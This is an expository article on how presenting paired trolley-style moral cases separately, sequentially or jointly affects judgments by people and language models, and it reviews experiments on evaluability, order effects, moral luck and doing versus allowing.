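# Judging paired moral cases together or apart: people and language models

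## Three ways to present a pair of moral cases

The trolley problem is a family of invented cases about killing one person to save several. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, there is no side track, and the bystander can save the five only by shoving somebody else into the trolley's path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, yet many people think that turning the switch is permissible and that pushing is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson set out the two cases in 1985, working from examples that Philippa Foot had published in 1967.

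Psychologists and philosophers show people pairs of cases like this one to find out which features of a case affect people's moral judgments. Researchers now also give them to language models, the programs that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter can present both cases at once, present one after the other, or give each person or model only one of them. The choice matters because people judge the same case differently depending on whether and when they see the other one.

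Paired cases are two scenarios that differ in one or a few features, so that a researcher can compare the verdicts. Switch and Push differ in at least two: in Push, the bystander uses a person's body to stop the trolley, and he also touches that person. To separate these features, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave some participants a case called Drop in place of Push. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that opens a trap door, and the victim falls into the path of the trolley. The victim's body still stops the trolley, but nobody touches him.

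### Separate, sequential and joint

In separate presentation, a judge gives a verdict on each case without seeing or remembering the other. With people, this usually takes two groups, one reading Switch and the other reading Push. In sequential presentation, the same judge reads Switch, gives a verdict, and then reads Push while remembering the first case and answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used sequential presentation and randomised which case came first. Randomising the order lets the experimenter look for an order effect, which is a change in the verdict on a case depending on whether the judge reads it first or second.

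In joint presentation, the judge sees both cases before judging either. Psychologists call this joint evaluation. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) used it with the trolley pair in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* to study how people reconcile two conflicting intuitions. A joint question can ask for a verdict on each act, or only which act is more permissible. An answer to the second question ranks the acts but doesn't show whether the judge would permit both or neither.

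For a language model, the arrangements differ only in the text the researcher sends. A model produces each answer from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including every earlier question and answer in the conversation. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the Claude models, compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the company used to train the model.

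The interface through which researchers usually query Claude is "stateless" (Anthropic, *Using the Messages API*). By default it keeps no record of a conversation, so the researcher's software sends the whole exchange again with each new question. For separate presentation, the researcher sends only Push. (An optional feature, still in beta, stores a conversation for a short while, and a researcher who uses it needs a new thread for each case.) For sequential presentation, the request contains Switch, the model's answer to Switch, and then Push. For joint presentation, one message contains both cases. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, call these arrangements single-item, sequential and battery. Because the researcher supplies the history, the researcher can also rewrite it and insert an "earlier answer" that the model never gave.

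A fresh conversation therefore removes the first case from what the model reads, as long as nothing else in the request mentions it. Anthropic explains that standing instructions and tool descriptions also count as context, so the experimenter has to make sure that the instructions don't mention Switch and that no memory tool carries notes from one conversation to the next.

A judge who knows the literature may think of the partner case even when the two cases are presented separately. The trolley problem is one of the most discussed examples in ethics, so a model that reads Push by itself in a fresh conversation has very probably been trained on texts that discuss Push alongside Switch. Philosophers are in much the same position. Schwitzgebel and Cushman expected that a philosopher who saw one runaway-boxcar case might guess what sort of case would come next, and they chose familiar wording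 partly for that reason.

People present a further difficulty because an experimenter who wants one person's verdict on both cases cannot clear that person's memory between them. The best available substitute is to wait, perhaps a week, and hope that the memory of the first case has faded. But people may also change their minds during the wait, even about a case that has stayed the same. In *How stable are moral judgments*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to rate the acts in a set of sacrificial dilemmas (cases where someone must die if others are to live) and to rate them again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names between sessions to make participants less likely to recognise the cases. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49 percent of the ratings changed, most of them only in degree, and 14 percent changed enough that the participant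 held a view in one week that they did not hold in the other.

People asked about the same case a week apart give the same judgment only about 86 percent of the time. If a person judges turning the switch permissible one week and condemns the push the next, some of the difference may be ordinary drift in that person's judgments.

### Agreement and consistency

A judge who permits turning the switch but condemns pushing gives verdicts that do not agree, because agreement means giving both cases the same verdict. Her verdicts may still be consistent. Two verdicts are consistent when they fit a single set of principles, and some respectable principles require different verdicts in these two cases.

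The best-known principle for distinguishing such cases is the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend while doing some good, even where it would be wrong to use the same harm as a means to that good. In Switch, the death on the side track does nothing to help the five, who would be just as safe if that track were empty. In Push, the plan works only if the victim's body stops the trolley. Someone who thinks harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect can therefore consistently permit switching and condemn pushing, and would have more to explain if they permitted both.

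Barak-Corren and colleagues compare double effect, which they call the intention principle, with two rivals, using Drop in place of Push. Under a simple utilitarian view, the right act is the one with the best outcome, so the bystander should act in both cases. Under what they call the action principle, actively harming someone is wrong whatever good comes of it, so the bystander should act in neither. Of the principles they discuss, only double effect gives different verdicts on the two cases.

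They use "consistency" to mean giving the same answer in both cases. This usage is fairly common in psychology, but it has an awkward result. A person who began the experiment with a settled belief in double effect, and gave it up once she saw the cases together, would count as having become more consistent, even though she may only have swapped one consistent position for another.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, gives a usable test for when different verdicts contradict each other. Anyone who makes a moral judgment about a scenario is committed to the same judgment about every scenario that differs from it in no morally relevant way. She imagines hearing the same trolley case in a Scottish accent. Someone who condemned the act when the case was read in one accent and permitted it in another would contradict herself, and no reasonable principle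 could justify the difference.

Switch and Push are harder because philosophers disagree about what the difference between them is and whether it is relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers take the usual pair of verdicts as evidence that an implicit principle distinguishing means from side effects guides moral judgment. Others deny that double effect can explain why turning the switch is permissible, and stay neutral on whether it is. In 2008, Thomson reversed her earlier view and argued that the bystander may not turn the switch. Someone who accepts this and also thinks pushing is wrong gives the same verdict in both cases, and is no less consistent for it. So neither a high nor a low rate of agreement shows that a judge is reasoning well.

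In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) used pairs of cases to test two other principles as well as double effect. According to the act-omission distinction, it is worse to do harm than to allow the same harm to happen. For example, it is worse to snatch a life preserver from a drowning man than to fail to offer him one's own. According to the principle of moral luck, the blame a person deserves can depend on results she did not control, so a drunk driver who happens to kill someone is more to blame than one who drove just as badly and got home safely. Someone who accepts the principle being tested should judge the two cases differently, and someone who rejects it should judge them the same. Experimenters therefore need to know what participants believe to tell whether their verdicts are consistent, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about general principles as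 well as cases.

### Scoring agreement

When each verdict is a plain "permissible" or "wrong", the experimenter scores agreement by counting the pairs in which the two verdicts match. With ratings, the experimenter must also decide whether agreement requires the same number or only the same side of the midpoint. For example, if a judge gives Switch a 5 and Push a 7 on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, the ratings agree only by the second standard, since both are on the bad side. The arithmetic below assumes plain verdicts.

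Let p be the rate at which judges permit turning the switch, and q the rate at which they permit pushing. Suppose first that the verdicts are independent, so that the verdict on one case carries no information about the verdict on the other. Both acts get permission at the rate pq, and both get condemned at the rate (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding these gives the rate of agreement:

agreement under independence = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

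Verdicts from the same judge need not be independent. People who permit pushing may nearly all permit the switch too, and this raises agreement without changing p or q. But there is a limit. The share of judges who permit both acts cannot be larger than the smaller of p and q, and the share who condemn both cannot be larger than the smaller of 1 − p and 1 − q. The two limits add up to a ceiling:

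highest possible agreement = 1 − |p − q|

No way of pairing up the verdicts can get past this ceiling unless p or q itself moves.

An invented example shows how much work the ceiling can do. Suppose that under separate presentation 80 percent permit turning the switch and 30 percent permit pushing, so that p = 0.8 and q = 0.3. Out of 100 pairs of verdicts:

| | Independent verdicts | Greatest possible overlap |
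|---|---|---|
| Permits both acts | 24 | 30 |
| Permits only turning the switch | 56 | 50 |
| Permits only pushing | 6 | 0 |
| Condemns both acts | 14 | 20 |
| Agreement | 38 | 50 |

Now the experimenter shows both cases together and finds agreement of 0.85. Chance matching would give only 0.38 and perfect overlap only 0.50, so judges must be treating at least one case differently from the way they treated it alone. The gap between the two rates, which was 0.5, can now be at most 0.15. The experimenter cannot tell from the agreement figure which rate moved, or in which direction. Judges may have become more willing to push or less willing to use the switch, so the experimenter has to check the new p and q.

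Had agreement risen only to 0.48, it would have been compatible with no change at all in either rate.

In sequential presentation, a judge who sees Switch first answers it before reading Push, so p should stay at 0.8 unless the judge knows from the instructions that a second case is coming. Agreement of 0.85 would then require judges to permit pushing at a rate of at least 0.65, and the whole change would have to be in their answers to Push.

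Real rates are estimates. With 50 verdicts on each case, the ceiling of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so we couldn't conclude that an agreement of 0.55 exceeds the ceiling, but we could for 0.85. In studies with many pairs, the independence formula has to be applied to each pair separately, because applying it to average rates can mislead. Suppose a judge always permits both acts in one pair and always condemns both in another. The average rates are both 0.5, so the formula gives an agreement of 0.5, although the judge's verdicts agreed every time. The ceiling can be computed more safely from the average rates, since the average agreement can never exceed it.

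Suppose, finally, that one group of people judged Switch and another judged Push. Because no one judged both cases, the experimenter has only the two rates, p and q. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, the share of people who would have given the same verdict on both cases could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. The data also cannot show whether any one person is consistent, since that would require knowing her verdicts on both cases and her principles.

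Demaree-Cotton draws a stronger conclusion than this from group data. She imagines an experiment in which 90 percent of one group call an act right and only 20 percent of another group do, where the groups differ only in how the experimenter worded the case. She infers that 70 percent of people would have judged differently under the other wording. That is the smallest share consistent with the numbers, and it is correct only if, as she assumes, nobody shifts in the opposite direction. If some people do, the share could be as high as 90 percent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, similarly argue that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves give an accurate estimate of how much framing affects moral judgment, and they ran a study in which the same people judged under both framings.

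A researcher can ask the same language model about both cases in separate conversations, so that it has no memory of one case when it judges the other. But fresh conversations yield only the two separate rates, p and q. No run on Switch is linked to any particular run on Push, so if the researcher pairs them up, the verdicts will agree at about the rate expected from independent judgments, whatever the model is like. Even on a single case, a model that permits turning the switch in 80 percent of fresh conversations will give the same verdict in two of them only 68 percent of the time. Among people, p = 0.8 may mean that four out of five firmly permit turning the switch and the fifth firmly condemns it, whereas for the model it means that a single judge gives different answers to the same question.

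## Human experiments comparing joint with separate judgment

The usual explanation of why a second option changes people's view of the first comes from consumer research. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) describes an experiment in which Hsee and Leclerc asked people to put a price on ice cream. One group saw seven ounces heaped in a five-ounce cup, another saw eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup, and a third saw both. People who saw only the seven-ounce serving offered more than people who saw only the eight-ounce serving, but those who saw both put a higher price on the eight ounces.

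The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains such reversals by what he calls evaluability. A feature is hard to evaluate if people who see it on its own can't tell whether it is good or bad. Hardly anyone knows what eight ounces of ice cream ought to cost, but everyone can see whether a cup is overfull or underfull, so people who see one cup price it by how full it looks. People who see both servings can tell that eight ounces is more than seven, so quantity counts for more and the look of the cup counts for relatively less. The ranking can reverse in this way only if one option is better on the feature that is easy to evaluate and the other is better on the feature that is hard to evaluate.

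Barak-Corren and colleagues give an example that is closer to ethics. One job pays you $75,000 and pays others with similar credentials the same. Another pays you $85,000 but pays them $95,000. People who consider one offer at a time tend to rate the equal one higher, while people who see both tend to prefer the one that pays them more. People can tell whether the pay is equal from one offer alone, but they need to see both to know that $85,000 is the better salary.

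In a moral case, the feature that is hard to judge alone might be the number of people saved, and the easy one the kind of act. Dropping a man in front of a train seems horrible without any comparison, but it is less obvious how much it matters that an act saves three people rather than five. Evaluability therefore suggests that joint presentation will make people more utilitarian. Barak-Corren and colleagues thought this likely, but they also thought comparison might lead people to look for a principle they could state, and "never kill" is as easy to state as "save the most".

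### The trolley pair as a single choice

In their first experiment, 300 people recruited online imagined standing beside the tracks as an empty boxcar broke loose. One group could divert it onto a side track, killing one workman and saving three. A second group could open a trap door, dropping one man into the boxcar's path and saving five. The third group faced both emergencies at once and could either reach one of the two switches in time or do nothing. All three groups answered the question "What would you do?"

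The experimenters made the numbers unequal so that each choice in the joint condition would fit one principle. Dropping the man leaves four people dead in all, diverting leaves six, and doing nothing leaves eight, so a utilitarian drops him. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect diverts, and someone who rejects all active killing does nothing.

Among people who saw just one case, 75.5 percent of those who could divert said they would, and 41 percent of those who could drop the man said they would. Among the 94 people who faced both options, 44.7 percent chose to drop the man, 37.2 percent did nothing, and 18.1 percent diverted.

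Much of the fall from 75.5 to 18.1 percent in the share who diverted could have happened without anyone changing her mind. A utilitarian who sees only the side track will divert to save three, but if she can save five instead by dropping the man, she will do that on the same principle. Only people who would divert but not drop were drawing the distinction made by double effect. They must make up at least 34.5 percent of people, the gap between the rates of diverting and dropping when the cases were judged separately. If they had kept to both verdicts when they saw the cases together, at least 34.5 percent should have diverted, but only about half that many did.

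The same calculation works for the second experiment, in which Barak-Corren and colleagues asked 201 people what they *would* do and another 309 what they *should* do. Someone might think she ought to drop the man but know that she could not bring herself to do it. In the table below, the figure before each arrow is calculated from the separate groups, assuming that everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar. The figure after the arrow is the percentage who made the corresponding choice when they saw both emergencies.

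| | Drop | Divert but not drop | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "would" | 41.0 → 44.7 | 34.5 → 18.1 | 24.5 → 37.2 |
| Second experiment, "would" | 41.4 → 42.5 | 46.1 → 23.0 | 12.5 → 34.5 |
| Second experiment, "should" | 38.4 → 45.6 | 34.6 → 18.9 | 27.0 → 35.6 |

If some people would drop but not divert, the middle group was even larger to begin with. It shrinks by about half in all three rows. In the first two rows, most of that decrease is matched by an increase in doing nothing. In the third, it is split fairly evenly between doing nothing and dropping. The increase in dropping was never statistically significant. The increase in doing nothing was borderline in the first experiment, clear for "would" in the second, and not significant for "should" taken alone.

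Comparison can thus make individuals more consistent, in the sense of treating both cases alike, while dividing the group. A person who would divert but not drop agrees with the utilitarian about diverting and with the person who rejects all killing about dropping. If she moves to either side, her two verdicts match, but she now disagrees about both cases with everyone on the other side. Based on the figures for the first experiment, the chance that two people picked at random disagree about both acts rises from about 20 percent to 33 percent. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe the result as a split into "two opposite hardline camps".

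They attribute the loss of the middle group to the limits of what people can put into words. In earlier research by Cushman and others, people who had judged two such cases differently could rarely state the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm, but could readily say that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A person who feels that dropping is wrong and wants a reason may settle on "don't kill anyone", and then find that this rules out diverting as well.

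The results from the joint condition call for caution for two reasons. First, participants chose one of three options instead of judging each act, so the experimenters had to infer what each person thought about both. The inference is weakest for those who did nothing, who may have rejected both acts or may only have wanted to avoid a horrible decision. Second, the joint condition changed the situation. Someone who sees only the boxcar case saves everyone she can by diverting it, but if she sees both emergencies, diverting it means leaving five people to die whom she could have rescued. She might hesitate for that reason without having given up double effect or any other principle.

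Adding an option can also shift choices for reasons that have little to do with moral principles. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examines attraction effects in ethical decisions. In an attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly inferior alternative to it is added. Barak-Corren and colleagues considered a related effect, the tendency to choose a compromise. Diverting was the natural compromise because its death toll was exactly halfway between those of the other two options, but people chose it least often.

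To learn more about the people who chose to do nothing, the experimenters told everyone in the joint condition of the second experiment to suppose that their first choice was no longer available. Someone who objects in general to using people should now prefer diverting, which uses nobody. But of the 62 people who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 to divert. When these answers are combined with everyone else's first choices, about 65 percent chose to drop the man and about a third to divert. So many of the people who first refused to kill did not also believe that killing as a side effect is better than killing as a means. Some may never have been very firm in their refusal, though the experimenters avoid concluding this.

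The third experiment, with 330 people, removed the option of doing nothing from the start. People who read one case rated the morality of acting from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.04 for diverting and 5.00 for dropping. People who read both cases rated which act was more moral, from −5 (dropping is much better) to 5 (diverting is much better). The ranking reversed, as evaluability predicts, but the lean toward dropping was slight, with an average of −0.45 (confidence interval −0.87 to −0.02). Many people must have rated the two acts as nearly equal or disagreed about which was better.

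Evaluability does less to explain why more people did nothing. Barak-Corren and colleagues point out that both trolley cases already set one life against several, so people probably noticed the numbers without a second case. They also note that people in shopping experiments gain nothing by turning down both ice creams, while turning down both acts in a moral choice lets people avoid causing harm themselves.

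### The same people before and after comparison

None of these experiments recorded any one person's verdicts changing, because different people saw the cases separately and together. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) tracked changes in individual people's verdicts, using five pairs of cases that the experimenters considered morally equivalent. Different answers within a pair would therefore be inconsistent, rather than a defensible use of double effect. In the main experiment, 1,313 people rated every case on a six-point scale and then went through the cases again. In the second round, one group again saw each case on its own screen. Another group saw the two cases of a pair on one screen, and a third saw them that way after a prompt that showed them their own first answers and asked whether these were consistent.

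In the first round, people gave different ratings to 62 percent of the pairs. In the second round, the difference disappeared in 38 percent of those pairs when people saw the cases separately again, in 52 percent when they saw them together, and in 51 percent when they also got the prompt. The experimenters also added up the gaps between each person's ratings, for a total that could range from 0 to 25. The average total fell from 5.11 to 3.68 with repeated separate presentation, and from 5.10 to 2.98 with joint presentation.

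The group that never saw the cases side by side is valuable because it shows how much answers changed without joint presentation. By the second round, these people had read both cases in every pair, and judging them again was enough for many to bring their answers closer together. More than half of the improvement appeared without joint presentation, but comparing only the first round with the joint round would have made all of it seem due to joint presentation.

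The third group, which was also prompted to check for consistency, had a slightly smaller average gap, 2.82. But on the measure the experimenters had chosen in advance, it did not do significantly better than the group shown both cases together without the prompt. People who admitted that their answers were inconsistent reduced the gap more than others did, though some admitted it and didn't change their answers, and others brought their answers closer together without admitting any inconsistency. Nearly half the inconsistencies remained at least in part even when both cases were on one screen.

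### Doing harm and allowing it

The act-omission distinction is much easier to state than double effect, so people might be expected to keep it if they drop double effect because they cannot put it into words. Bartels tested this with seven policy problems in which an official either does harm to prevent a greater harm or lets the greater harm happen. In one, 600 children will die of a disease unless they are vaccinated, but the vaccine will kill some of them. Julie refuses to kill any child, and all 600 die. Rich calculates that the vaccine will kill 480 and goes ahead. In all seven problems, acting destroyed 80 percent of what was at stake, while refusing to act let all of it be lost.

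Bartels also asked participants whether they held a protected value, here the belief that harming something is wrong however great the benefit. Forty-eight undergraduates judged the officials one at a time, rating their approval from 1 to 8. Where they held no protected value, their average rating was 5.39 for the official who acted and 4.17 for the one who refused. Where they held one, the averages were 4.30 and 4.07, a much smaller difference.

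About two months later, 32 of the same students judged both officials in each problem after reading about both. This time they approved more of acting in all seven problems, whether or not they held a protected value. Approval changed most in the vaccine case. Among students who believed that killing the children could never be justified, average approval of Rich rose from 2.2 when he appeared alone to 5.2 when he appeared beside Julie, while average approval of Julie stayed at 3.6.

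Bartels concludes that in joint evaluation, total harm influenced approval and the distinction between doing and allowing did not. The experiment supports the first claim but cannot establish the second, because acting always led to the smaller loss. A student who thought it somewhat worse to kill than to let die, but cared more about saving a fifth of the children, would also have preferred Rich, the official who acted. To show that the distinction had no influence, Bartels would have needed a pair in which the official who acted and the one who refused caused the same number of deaths.

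The students also had more information in the joint condition. When they read Julie's story alone, they learned only that the vaccine would kill "some number" of children; the figure of 480 appeared only in Rich's story. Some of the change may therefore have come from knowing more about the alternative rather than from comparing the cases. Everyone also judged the cases separately first and jointly second, so time and practice could have affected their ratings. Ordinary drift over two months could make ratings less consistent, but it is unlikely to have shifted them toward acting in every problem.

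### Two killings and three reversals

The largest difference in numbers appears in *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024), which describes six studies with 719 people in all. The studies compare killing somebody directly and violently to save many people with killing somebody through an intervening mechanism to save a few. The researchers report three reversals in how people rank such acts, but only the first is between separate and joint presentation.

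*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, an earlier poster on this work by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports results from 305 people who judged six pairs of this kind. Direct killing saved 100 people and indirect killing saved 5. When the cases were presented separately, direct killings averaged 0.13 and indirect killings 1.32, on a scale where higher numbers mean more right. When they were presented together, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. The change in the gap was statistically significant, but a gap of 0.09 is close to a tie when individual ratings have a standard deviation of almost 3. In this sample, joint presentation removed the preference for indirect killing but created little preference for direct killing. The later paper reports the reversal both when different people judged in each mode and when the same people judged in both.

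When the cases were judged together, the rating of direct killing rose by 0.46 points and that of indirect killing fell by 0.82. If people had only begun to take the 100 lives more seriously, the rise for direct killing should have been the larger change. Indirect killing seems to have been rated lower because it appeared next to a more violent act, or next to one that saved many more lives. Something similar may have happened with diverting the boxcar.

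The other two reversals depend on what the researchers asked. In a *matching* task, participants see both killings with one of the numbers missing, and fill in the number that would make the two acts equally right. If someone answers that direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as acceptable as indirect killing that saves 5, this implies that direct killing to save 100 is the better act. In a *choice* task, participants say which act is more right. In the second reversal, according to the poster, matching answers favoured the direct killing in 92 percent of pairs, while choices favoured it in 60 percent (97 participants, divided between the tasks).

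The third replaces choice with *rating*, where participants score how right each act is. The 93 participants' answers favoured direct killing in 93 percent of pairs by matching and 53 percent by rating. Answers by choice and rating both favoured direct killing slightly more often than not, so the majority view did not reverse in either comparison, but individual rankings did. When 134 undergraduates did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, their answers favoured direct killing in 86 percent of pairs by matching and 53 percent by choice or rating. Students who said they relied more on intuition were somewhat more likely to contradict themselves.

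Matching questions require people to give a number of lives, which probably keeps their attention on numbers. People saw both killings together in these tasks and still ranked them differently depending on the question. So no single joint verdict can settle what people think, because the verdict depends on how the experimenter asks about the two cases.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found much the same pattern in cases that don't involve killing. Across three studies, 500 people without medical training compared pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave the patient a better quality of life. Participants prioritized effectiveness more often in matching than in choice or rating, whether different people or the same people did the tasks.

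In their third study, Lemli and Landy found that participants gave more priority to effectiveness in joint than in sequential presentation. Someone in the sequential condition can remember the first treatment while she judges the second, so she isn't short of a reference point for that judgment. But her first judgment came before she had one, and she may not have gone back to revise it. (Whether it also matters which case comes first is a question for experiments on order.)

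### Luck and blame

In the experiments so far, comparison made people give less weight to how a harm comes about. It can also make them give less weight to outcomes. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery wrote two stories about a mother bathing her two-year-old son. When the phone rings, she tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one story, the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, while in the other, Beth returns to find her son standing where she left him.

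In the first study, 196 people each read about one mother and rated how wrong her conduct was, how blameworthy she was, how impermissible it was to leave the boy, and how much punishment she deserved. In the second, 95 people read both stories before rating both mothers. In the third, 89 people said whether they agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, and did the same for wrongness, impermissibility and punishment. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the two mothers' average ratings, divided by the spread of the ratings. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

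| | Effect of outcome, separate | Effect of outcome, joint | Rated both mothers the same, joint | Agreed they were equal, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% | 87% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 87% |
| Impermissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% | 82% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% | 52% |

The effect of outcome on blame shrank from 0.39 to 0.24 when people saw both mothers, and 87 percent of them blamed the two equally. The rest still rated them differently, which was enough to produce a significant difference in the averages. The confidence intervals for the two effect sizes overlap a good deal, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. We also can't say how much of an increase the 87 percent is, since nobody in the separate condition judged both mothers. The joint study also always told Anna's story first.

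Punishment was the exception. More than a third of the people who saw both stories punished the mothers differently, and only about half agreed that the two deserved the same punishment. People may think the law should respond to a death even when the parent who caused it was no more at fault than one who was lucky, or they may be less willing to ignore outcomes when choosing a penalty.

Kneer and Machery also asked why outcomes matter so much when people read only one story. They gave 566 people one story each and asked what the mother knew, what she should have realised, and how likely an accident had been. Whether the boy drowned made no difference to what people thought the mother knew or believed. But when he drowned, people put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent when he did not, and they agreed more strongly that the mother should have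 seen the danger. Knowing that the boy died makes his death look more likely in retrospect, which makes leaving him seem more negligent.

Evaluability can explain why a second story would weaken this effect, though Kneer and Machery did not test the explanation in their joint condition. A reader with one story cannot easily judge how dangerous it is to leave a two-year-old by a filling bath for five minutes, so she takes the ending as a clue. A reader with both stories can see that the two mothers did the same thing and ran the same risk. Only the ending differs, and she has to decide whether it should count.

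The reader must also decide whether the difference between diverting and dropping matters, though she may have trouble saying what that difference is. She can make her verdicts agree by ignoring the drowning in one pair of cases and the use of a man's body in the other, but most people's stated principles support only the first choice. Kneer and Machery cite earlier surveys in which between 63 and 90 percent of people, asked about luck in the abstract, denied that it should affect moral judgment.

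### Principles that comparison reveals or creates

Suppose a man who sees the cases separately would divert the boxcar and would not drop anyone through the trap door, but chooses the drop when he sees them together. Perhaps the number of deaths mattered most to him all along, but horror at the trap door kept him from acting on that until he saw five lives beside three. Or perhaps he had no settled view of how to weigh the two considerations, and when he had to choose, he went with the one that was easier to defend. The experimenter would record the same change of verdict either way.

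Asking people about their principles beforehand helps a little, but the results are mixed. With luck and blame, the joint verdicts fit what most people say in the abstract, as we would expect if the comparison had brought out a principle they already held. By contrast, some of Bartels's students, who answered the questions about protected values at the start of each session, declared that killing the children was wrong whatever the benefit, and shortly afterwards gave moderate approval to the official who did it. If seeing Rich beside Julie revealed a principle, it was not the one they had just stated. But they may have endorsed that rule only because the question about it mentioned killing and not the 600 who would otherwise die.

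Landy and colleagues take their reversals to support the view that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot, to suit the task. Barak-Corren and colleagues conclude that explicit principles can shape a moral judgment as a person forms it, as well as justify it afterwards. Both claims could be true of the same person. Neither establishes whether she held the principle before she saw the second case, which matters for deciding which of her verdicts deserves more trust.

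A researcher could test people again a month later with a single new case. If the comparison had only pushed them into a convenient answer, its effect should have worn off by then. But if they still applied the same principle, they might have held it before the experiment or picked it up during the comparison.

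## Human experiments varying the order of two cases

People are less likely to approve of turning the switch after judging Push, but judging Switch first has little effect on whether they approve of pushing. In a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94 percent of those who judged Switch first found turning the switch acceptable, compared with 78 percent of those who judged Push first. Just under half found pushing acceptable in either order.

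Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same asymmetry in several older experiments. In 1996, for instance, Petrinovich and O'Neill had combined a version of Switch with two ways of saving five dying people at the cost of one healthy person's life: a fatal brain scan, and the removal of his organs. On a scale from −5 to 5, agreement with turning the switch averaged 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it came last, while agreement with the other two acts hardly changed. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noticed something similar in his classes. Most of his students permit turning the switch, but considerably fewer do if he has just asked them about the organ case. (Professional philosophers show order effects too.)

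### From Push to Switch in small steps

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel proposed that order affects the verdict on an act only if people tend to approve of the act when they read the case alone, and only if they judge it right after another act that they disapprove of.

The experimenters also expected more carry-over between similar cases. Push differs from Switch in several ways, any of which may give a participant a reason to treat the two cases differently. So the experimenters put three cases between Push and Switch, which they called Trap, Redirect and Run Over, to make neighbouring cases differ as little as possible.

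One hundred students in Göttingen each judged one case. Another 50 people then judged all five on a computer, one at a time, and could not go back to change a rating. Half started with Push and ended with Switch, and the other half saw the cases in reverse order. In every case, a railway employee called Karl could save three workers by doing something that would kill one stranger. Participants rated whether he should do it, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). The table counts ratings of 3 or below as opposition.

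| | Push | Trap | Redirect | Run Over | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, case judged alone | 1.95 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Average rating, Switch first | 2.16 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.08 |
| Average rating, Push first | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.68 |
| Opposed, case judged alone | 80% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Opposed, Switch first | 76% | 52% | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| Opposed, Push first | 80% | 80% | 72% | 72% | 68% |

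Most people who saw Switch first approved of turning the switch, while most people who saw Push first did not. In earlier experiments, seeing Push first had lowered approval of Switch, but not enough for the average participant to oppose it.

Push got the same average rating in both orders. It had plenty of room to rise on a six-point scale, so a floor effect can't explain the asymmetry. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of half a point. In a larger replication, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023, *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*) gave Switch and Push to 162 people. Judging Push first lowered the ratings of Switch by 0.60 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but judging Switch first made no significant difference to Push.

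Small samples also make some of the other figures in the table unreliable. The people who judged Switch first had not yet judged anything else, so their situation was much like that of the students who judged it alone. Yet 32 percent of them opposed turning the switch, compared with 15 percent of the students. A 17-point gap can therefore appear without any difference in order, while the gap between the two orders is 36 points.

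Trap didn't fit the original claim. People who judged it alone disapproved of it slightly on average, so under that claim its rating shouldn't have depended on order, but it fell by more than a point when Push came first. Wiegmann and colleagues revised the claim so that order can affect the second act's rating even if people don't normally approve of that act, as long as they object to it less than to the first.

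The individual answers show how the averages came about. Of the 25 people who began with Push, 20 opposed pushing, and only three of those approved of acting by the time they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 opposed acting by the time they reached Push. (The paper sometimes counts 18 instead of 17, which doesn't affect the argument.) Similarity between neighbouring cases may help a verdict carry over, but the steps were equally small in both directions, so similarity can't explain why opposition carries over so much better than approval.

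It isn't certain that similarity strengthened the effect, either. No group went straight from Push to Switch, so the only comparison is with other experiments that used different participants and wording. People who reached Switch last had been asked about four other killings, and most had opposed all four. Opposing four killings in a row may have affected their answers as much as the small differences between one case and the next.

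### Emotion, causal structure and consistency

One explanation of the asymmetry comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In its early form, the theory holds that a quick emotional response leads people to judge it wrong to kill one person to save five, while slower deliberation leads them to judge it acceptable. On this account, reading Push first arouses an aversion that lingers and makes Switch seem worse. Someone who reads Switch first weighs the lives and approves, but Push still arouses the aversion, which overrides her calculation. If this is right, the order effect should depend on how upsetting the first case is, and should disappear if nobody gets upset.

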